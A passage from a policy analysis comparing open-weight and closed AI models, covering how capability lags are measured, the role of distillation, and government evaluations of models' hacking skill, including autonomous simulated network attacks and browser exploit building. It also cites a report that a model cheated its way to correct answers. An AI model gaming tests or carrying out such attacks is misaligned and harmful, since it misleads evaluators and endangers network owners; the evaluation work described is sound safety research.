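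These shares are a poor guide to the whole market. The data company YipitData thinks OpenRouter's users are probably price-sensitive, and it has seen them move to cheap models much faster than other customers. Shares measured in tokens also give cheap models more weight than shares measured in spending would. Between early January and mid-November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold but spending grew only 7.6-fold. A model from a Chinese laboratory is also not necessarily open-weight.

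Broader measures favour American companies, most of whose leading models are closed. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* estimates that American models received 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025. UA.News reports that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put the American share of app downloads at 81% in the third quarter of 2026. But web traffic figures don't count organisations that download a model and run it privately, as the Conversable Economist (2026) points out.

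Hugging Face counted 3 billion downloads of Qwen's weights in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. One automated system can download the same file many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. Open models earned 4% of global AI revenue, according to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report*, which summarises Mozilla's July report. Their low prices partly explain this small share.

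The figures are consistent with each other if open-weight models are used for a large share of cost-conscious developers' work and a small share of everything else. In that case, a ban would hurt many businesses, but this level of use doesn't show that the economy depends on these models.

### What supporters concede

The signers of the July letter write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They defend distillation in general but accept targeted legal action against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models. Huxiu complains that they never say how to tell lawful distillation from unlawful extraction.

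The signers reject a prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That wording could allow limits on a model proven dangerous, depending on what counts as proof. If a controlled test is enough, their position is close to that of Amodei and Hassabis, who want dangerous models tested before release. If the harm must happen first, the limits would come too late, because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

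Some supporters reject even a limit based on tests. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. His firm later signed the more moderate letter.

### Do the benefits need the most capable weights?

Much of the case for openness would survive a limit on the few most capable models. Demirer and colleagues looked at which models business customers used in 2025 and found that at least 90% of tokens went to models well below the best available. Translation and role-play relied on much weaker models. Programming was an exception and stayed close to the frontier.

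Other evidence also suggests that private hosting, low prices and national models could probably withstand a delay of several months. Stanford HAI writes that when DeepSeek released V3 and R1, users liked them because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, although other models were better at some tasks. Rakuten launched Japan's largest model on a base that DeepSeek had first published more than a year earlier, in December 2024. However, the 2025 data reflect the prices of the time, and some customers might have chosen a better model if they could have afforded it.

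Other benefits depend more on how close open models are to the frontier. GLM-5.2 was a plausible substitute in June because it performed nearly as well as the best closed models on several benchmarks. A model a year older would have been a poor substitute. Competition for programmers' business and research on dangerous capabilities also require strong models, although for research, a developer could instead give selected researchers the weights under secure conditions. Defenders may need strong models too. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July after Fable 5's safeguards interfered with its analysis of the attack, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

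A delay would also burden users much less than a fixed danger threshold. Users of open weights already wait about four months to get the capabilities of closed models, and waiting another six would mostly inconvenience programmers. Under a fixed threshold, the burden would grow every year. As training methods improve, smaller and cheaper models would reach the threshold, and models that are good at writing software tend to be good at finding its flaws. Eventually the rule could cover most of the coding models that businesses want. To avoid this, regulators would have to raise the threshold as defences improved, or developers would have to remove the dangerous skill and leave the rest, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

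## How far open-weight models trail the frontier in general capability

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. That estimate uses a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up, and a stricter rule applied to the same scores gives six months. Other published estimates for models from the same year range from two to eight months. These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things.

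### Score gaps and time gaps

A chart of capability scores over time can show one rising line for the best closed model and a lower one for the best open-weight model. The vertical distance between the lines on a given date is the score gap. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is how long ago a closed model reached the best open-weight model's current score.

The speed of progress links the two:

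lag ≈ score gap ÷ points the frontier gains per year

Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the same type of model as DeepSeek-R1. At this rate, Epoch's average gap of 8 points between open and closed models equals almost seven months of progress. If closed developers slowed down, the same 8-point gap would amount to a longer delay.

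Epoch AI calculates the ECI from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch uses the models tested on several to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. Models that do well on the harder benchmarks score higher. This lets Epoch place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale, even though the tests that challenged the older model are now too easy to be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

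### How Epoch decides that an open model has caught up

Epoch AI repeats the same procedure for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available by that day.
2. Look back through the models that have held the overall record, and find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model.
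3. Count the days since then.

The lag is the average of these daily counts.

Step 2 needs a definition of "significantly better" because each ECI score is estimated from a limited number of test results. Epoch bases its definition on a bootstrap, a standard way to measure how much a result depends on the particular data used. It randomly samples its benchmark scores with replacement, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's ECI from that sample, and repeats the process many times.

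In each sample, Epoch compares the new scores of the open model and the older record holder. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch considers it to have plausibly caught up. Comparing the two within the same sample matters because dropping a benchmark may raise or lower both scores together.

The 5% rule favours open models, because an open model that loses to an older closed model in 94 samples out of 100 still counts as level with it. If the open model's main score must be strictly higher than the closed model's, Epoch's estimate grows from four months to six. The 5% rule is reasonable for avoiding claims of a gap that the data cannot confirm. For planning, six months seems the better central estimate, because the 5% rule resolves nearly every doubt in the open model's favour.

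Epoch calculates the score gap by subtracting the best open score from the best overall score on each day and averaging the differences. The average gap is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

### One model's lag, worked through

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, during the period Epoch studied. It was the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch's data at the time. Epoch revises its scores when new benchmark results come in and has done so since, so this example uses both the original and the revised scores.

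| | Scores in May 2026 | Scores in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 151.60 | 151.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153.45 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026), best closed model on 20 April | 157.73 | 158.55 |
| Lag, strict rule | 153 days | 153 days |
| Score gap | 6.13 points | 7.55 points |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so closed models had passed its level five months earlier, on 18 November. The revision did not change this lag, but it widened the score gap by about 1.5 points.

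Under the 5% rule, Epoch would count Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro if it beat that model in at least 5% of the bootstrap samples, which seems likely because their scores are only 2 points apart. Kimi K2.6's lag would then run from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro set the next record, and would be 130 days, or a little over four months.

Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. On the August scores, the gap grew from 7.55 points to 10.71, while the lag grew by only three days, because a strong closed release widens the score gap immediately but the lag grows only as time passes.

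### Other measurements

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them non-public, and borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

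p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

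Raschka's measurement of the lag, dated 3 December 2026, is the most recent. He counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model, average from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
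| Epoch AI | Best open model, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo at release, 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

Discussions of this gap often cite another Epoch AI finding, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This figure compares countries rather than open and closed models, so it leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were among the best open-weight models of 2024, and can include Chinese models whose developers have not released the weights.

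### Why the measurements differ

Most of the difference between Epoch AI's four-month estimate and CAISI's eight-month estimate disappears when both measure the same model in the same way. On Epoch's August scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.24 points, just short of GPT-5. Under the strict rule, it was 260 days (eight and a half months) behind when DeepSeek released it, which agrees with CAISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 was 210 days behind, close to CAISI's estimate of six months.

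The headline figures differ partly because Epoch follows whichever open model is best on each day. In late April that was Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro and scored almost 2 points more. The 5% rule accounts for much of the remaining difference.

Raschka's figures are lower partly because he measures on release day, when an open model's lag is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November and, unchanged, 93 days behind on 3 December. A model that is L days behind at release and remains the best open model for T days has an average lag of L + T/2 over that time. If K3.1 Pro remained the best open model for 100 days, it would average 114 days behind, nearly twice the release-day figure. The release-day lag is useful to a company choosing a model that day, while the average shows how old the best freely available capability is on a typical day.

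Another way to reduce the effect of timing is to fit a trend line through each group's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers this kind of regression because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. The blogger accepts, however, that the answer depends on the type of line and that a smooth line hides sudden changes, such as one unusually good model.

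All these measurements leave out closed models that nobody outside the laboratory has tested. Epoch warns that closed developers sometimes hold back their best systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate of the lag is too short. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give two examples that indicate the size of this effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

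Adding four months to every lag would be too much, because open developers also spend time testing before they publish. But measured from the end of training, the lag is probably longer than any figure in the table. Publication dates are the right starting point for asking what attackers could already get from a closed service, while the date a laboratory gave defenders early access is the right one for asking how long those defenders have had to prepare.

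### How the gap depends on the test

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 range from a tie to a wide deficit. The table gives percentages for five of CAISI's benchmarks. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
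| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 scores within the margin of error of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, but gets only about half of Mythos Preview's score on PortBench. The first two rows alone would suggest that open models have caught up, while the last row alone would suggest they have not.

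Test scores are a poor guide to which model is better once every strong model answers more than 90% of the questions correctly. The remaining questions may be ambiguous or wrongly marked, and a large difference in ability can hardly show up. The two software tests leave more room for differences to show, but the size of the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench.

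SWE-Bench Verified, unlike PortBench, is public, so a developer can train on tasks that closely resemble it, or its questions can enter the training data by accident. Epoch says the evidence suggests that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-model developers work harder at raising public scores. DeepSeek's own results fit this explanation. V4 Pro matched models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but only models eight months old on CAISI's. A developer has an incentive to choose tests that flatter its model, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated software test.

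Secrecy cannot fully explain the gap, because open models also trail on public tests that involve long chains of actions. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the science questions of GPQA but more than 10 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified. A GPQA question takes one good response, whereas SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing a program by reading files, running code, and noticing and fixing mistakes. An error at any of these steps may cause the model to fail the task.

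Test conditions also affect the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for the capability tests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers therefore get a somewhat less useful product than those scores imply, particularly for hacking tasks.

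Experience with the largest open models is consistent with the PortBench results. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better tools and largely to benchmarks being a poor guide to real work. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

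The longer lags are probably more relevant to safety. Open models are close to the current frontier at providing facts but further behind at carrying out long technical projects alone. AISI's hacking tests show a similar pattern, with a lag of four to seven months on narrow skills and, Clark reports, a little longer on extended exercises.

### Why open models follow so quickly

Developing a new kind of model involves many failed experiments, most of which a follower can skip. After OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner, other developers knew the approach was worth the money. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published a paper describing its training method, which any other laboratory could then follow. Open developers also copy from one another. For example, the architecture of Moonshot's Kimi K2 is very close to that of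 DeepSeek V3.

Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a cycle. A closed laboratory makes an advance, trains an impressive model and pulls ahead. Competitors then reverse-engineer the advance and close the gap. Companies can keep their code private, but researchers change jobs, and anyone who pays for access can study how a model behaves.

A developer catching up to the frontier also needs less computing power. Epoch's May table lists 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for training DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. V4 Pro came within a point of GPT-5 eight and a half months later, with about a seventh of the computation. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. The general direction is less doubtful, because R1's May 2025 version scored about 16 points higher than the original GPT-4 with an estimated fifth of the computation. Better training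 methods account for some of this saving, and some may come from training on the outputs of another company's model. Chips have also become cheaper for a given amount of work.

### What distillation contributes

In the original form of distillation, a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain far more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Customers of a closed service normally cannot see all of them, so a developer distilling a rival's model usually has to work from text alone. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves its answers, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student to make the remaining answers more likely. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

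In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the companies had sought Claude's skills in areas such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic, which competes with all three, identified them from its own account data, which outsiders cannot check.

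Even if every figure is right, the accusation does not show how much the developers gained. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions used to train a base model, but large for post-training, which needs fewer, higher-quality examples. DeepSeek's share would be only 300 million tokens.

The number of exchanges also does not predict which company has the best model. MiniMax had the most exchanges, but its M3 scored 147.76 points on Epoch's August scores, less than DeepSeek V4 Pro and well below Kimi K3's 157.33. The three companies differ in many other ways, including model size, and Anthropic can count only the accounts it caught. Still, if distillation were the main thing keeping open models near the frontier, MiniMax would probably score higher.

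Nobody has a settled estimate of distillation's share. Measuring it would require training the same large model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and comparing the two on tests that neither the student nor the teacher had seen. Distillation may help more with some skills than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws.

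How much distillation shortens the lag matters for policy. If it explains most of the short lag, closed developers could lengthen the lag by policing their users' accounts, but even perfect policing would add little if the main causes are published research and cheaper computation. The evidence so far is consistent with distillation contributing to the short lag without being the decisive factor.

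### Whether the gap is closing

In 2024 Epoch estimated that open models were about a year behind. Much of the apparent improvement from that estimate to the later figures of three and four months comes from a change of method. The 2024 estimate relied on individual benchmarks and training computation, whereas the later figures use the ECI. The three-month average also covers 2023 and most of 2024, when the older method found a lag of about a year.

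Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the gap is closing. They divide the history of language models into three periods and use different benchmarks for each. For each period, they measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model. In the early period, Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. In the reasoning period, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current period, which they say began when reliable agents arrived, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

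Three periods is a small sample, and the result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 came out only 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks, but open models took six months to pass it. The choice of tests also matters. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* looked at some of the same models on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. The updated R1 did not catch up with o1 on those tasks, and no open model had done so 11 months after o1-preview came out. The paper tentatively concluded that the gap was not shrinking.

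Epoch's scores provide a further check because they cover both periods on one scale. The table compares the strict release-day lags calculated from Epoch's August 2026 scores with Raschka's, for models that appear in at least one of the two.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on Epoch's scores | Lag in Raschka's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 33 days | 71 days |
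| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 34 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 204 days | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 153 days | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 210 days | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 144 days | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | – | 64 days |

On Epoch's scores, the lag grew during 2025 and then moved up and down without a clear trend. Raschka's four lag figures rise and then fall. The two sources differ by more than three months on R1 because they rank it differently against OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch's index places R1 above o1-preview, so Epoch measures the lag from the full o1 in December 2024. On the index Raschka used, o1-preview had already reached R1's level in September 2024. When closed models improve in large steps, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months.

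Score gaps are also hard to compare across indexes and over time. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that at the end of April the best open models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5, which scored 60 on the company's index. Those points are not ECI points, and the company changes the index's tests between versions, so the gap cannot be compared with one from a year earlier.

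K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is the shortest in Raschka's count, and it may mark the start of a real narrowing. But it is a release-day figure for one model on one index. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about three months further behind in early December. The cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe suggests that the lag will lengthen again whenever a closed developer finds something new. Policies based on the lag should allow for a range of two to eight months.

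## How far they trail in cyber and biological capability

A general score is a weak guide to whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. Hacking and biology contribute only a little to an index like the ECI, and developers can raise or lower one skill without moving the average much. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, but only GLM-5.3 has produced complete exploits on the main public test of that skill. (An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed.) Moonshot instead tried to hold down Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill while improving its other skills.

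CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by about six months in general capability but only four months in hacking, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

### AISI's tasks and its simulated network

For its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering, web security and cryptography. It rates each task's difficulty by the experience a person would typically need to solve it.

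| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. However, the comparison at the top level is based on only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

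AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

On this simulation, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking skill. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier, outside the range of four to seven months in AISI's headline.

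AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The difference matters for forecasting, because open models could overcome the second problem by getting better at long tasks in general, without any training in hacking.

The testers did little to improve the open models' performance, so AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them. The simulation is also easier than a real attack on a well-defended company, because no defenders respond and tripping an alarm has no penalty. This makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against such a company, but it doesn't obviously favour open or closed models.

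### A shorter lag, but perhaps not a smaller gap

In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months. The fall to four to seven months is good evidence that two strong models arrived quickly, but two models provide little evidence of a trend.

A shorter lag also doesn't mean that the models are closer in ability, because the frontier has been moving faster. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. If the length doubles every D months, then with a lag of L months the frontier can handle tasks longer than open models can by a factor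 of

2^(L/D)

At the midpoint of each range, a lag of 8 months and a doubling time of 8 months put the best closed model ahead by a factor of 2. A lag of 5.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months put it ahead by a factor of about 2.25. The wait for an equivalent open model therefore fell by almost a third, while the best closed model's advantage stayed about the same or grew slightly.

Open models are also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run of the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

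Someone could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help with tasks the model solves occasionally, but not if it gets stuck at the same place every time. In a real network, each failed attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice.

### Kimi K3 and the exploit test

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights.

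One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scores the result as the percentage of 16 milestones reached, from triggering the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without completing an exploit.

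Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The gap was larger at the top milestone, arbitrary code execution. K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, from earlier in July, gives percentages for ExploitBench and for a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed program.

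| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% here and 24% in the joint assessment, so differences of two or three points between models probably mean little. The order of the closed models also depends on the test. Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but slightly behind on the puzzles.

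In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Reaching step 17 takes less than half the total effort, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. K3's result shows that an open-weight model can finish the attack, but not how reliably, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

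The institutes' assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking level on ExploitBench alone. They did not convert that estimate into a lag in months. The security research firm Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The firm found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 produced no verified solutions on its harder set of problems.

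### Preparation time

AISI cares about the lag mainly because it gives defenders preparation time. In symbols,

preparation time = date an equally skilled open model is released − date defenders get access to the closed one

Mythos Preview is the clearest example. In April 2026 Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic researchers, reports that these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An organisation outside the programme could benefit from fixes to the software it bought, but it could not use Mythos Preview to check its own systems, so it had less time, or none, to prepare them.

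After a flaw is found, someone also has to write the fix, ship it and get users to install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An openly published fix can therefore help an attacker in the days before users receive it, and a long preparation time does little for defenders if fixes are still slow to reach users when it ends.

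### Why the April 2026 jump makes old lags a weak guide

Researchers can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up with some older closed one. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June because it matched models from February. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April. AISI describes these as two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. It warns that GLM-5.2's quick catch-up with the February models does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

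If open developers are usually five months behind and the frontier suddenly makes five months' worth of ordinary progress, they will need ten months to reach the new level at their ordinary pace. They may need much less if the jump came from a method that others can easily copy, so the earlier lag isn't enough to predict how long they will take.

The Decoder reports that both April models substantially exceeded even AISI's faster trend, which has a doubling time of 4.7 months, and that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-off. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid a large difference in exploit building. Newer tests, including ExploitBench, showed the difference clearly.

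### Whether GLM-5.3 has matched the jump

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, is the open model most likely to have caught up with Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. These percentages count only complete exploits, so they are not comparable with CAISI's milestone scores. On a separate internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

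Anthropic favours testing open models before release and competes with Z.ai, so it has reasons to stress the danger, but it gains nothing commercially by announcing that a cheap rival nearly equals a model it had kept restricted. Government testers at Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

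CAISI's parent agency, NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months on its Cyber ECI, an index of hacking skill. That gap is longer than Epoch's four-month average for general capability, although the two figures cover different models and periods.

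| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack | more than 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | 4 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Hacking assessment | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 months |

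The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ on whether it has matched the April jump. Since it launched in August, a four-month lag puts it level with the frontier in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, while a lag of six to seven months puts it level with the frontier in January or February, before either model existed. Both estimates could be reasonable if GLM-5.3 has caught up in building exploits but not in other parts of hacking.

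Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents that require a model to plan an attack, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had first seen the same kind of progress in GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, The Straits Times reports.

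GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview within five months at one important skill, building exploits for a browser engine. There is no comparable evidence that it matches Mythos Preview in long attacks on networks. The best closed models had also improved by then. In the joint assessment in July, the leading American models completed exploits for almost half of the ExploitBench flaws, while Mythos Preview had succeeded in 14% of attempts in Anthropic's tests. The two sets of tests used different methods, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss.

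Z.ai's own figures are more favorable to its model. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether models can find known vulnerabilities, which was higher than both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai could presumably test only the public versions of those two models, and their safeguards may have lowered their scores by blocking some of the tasks.

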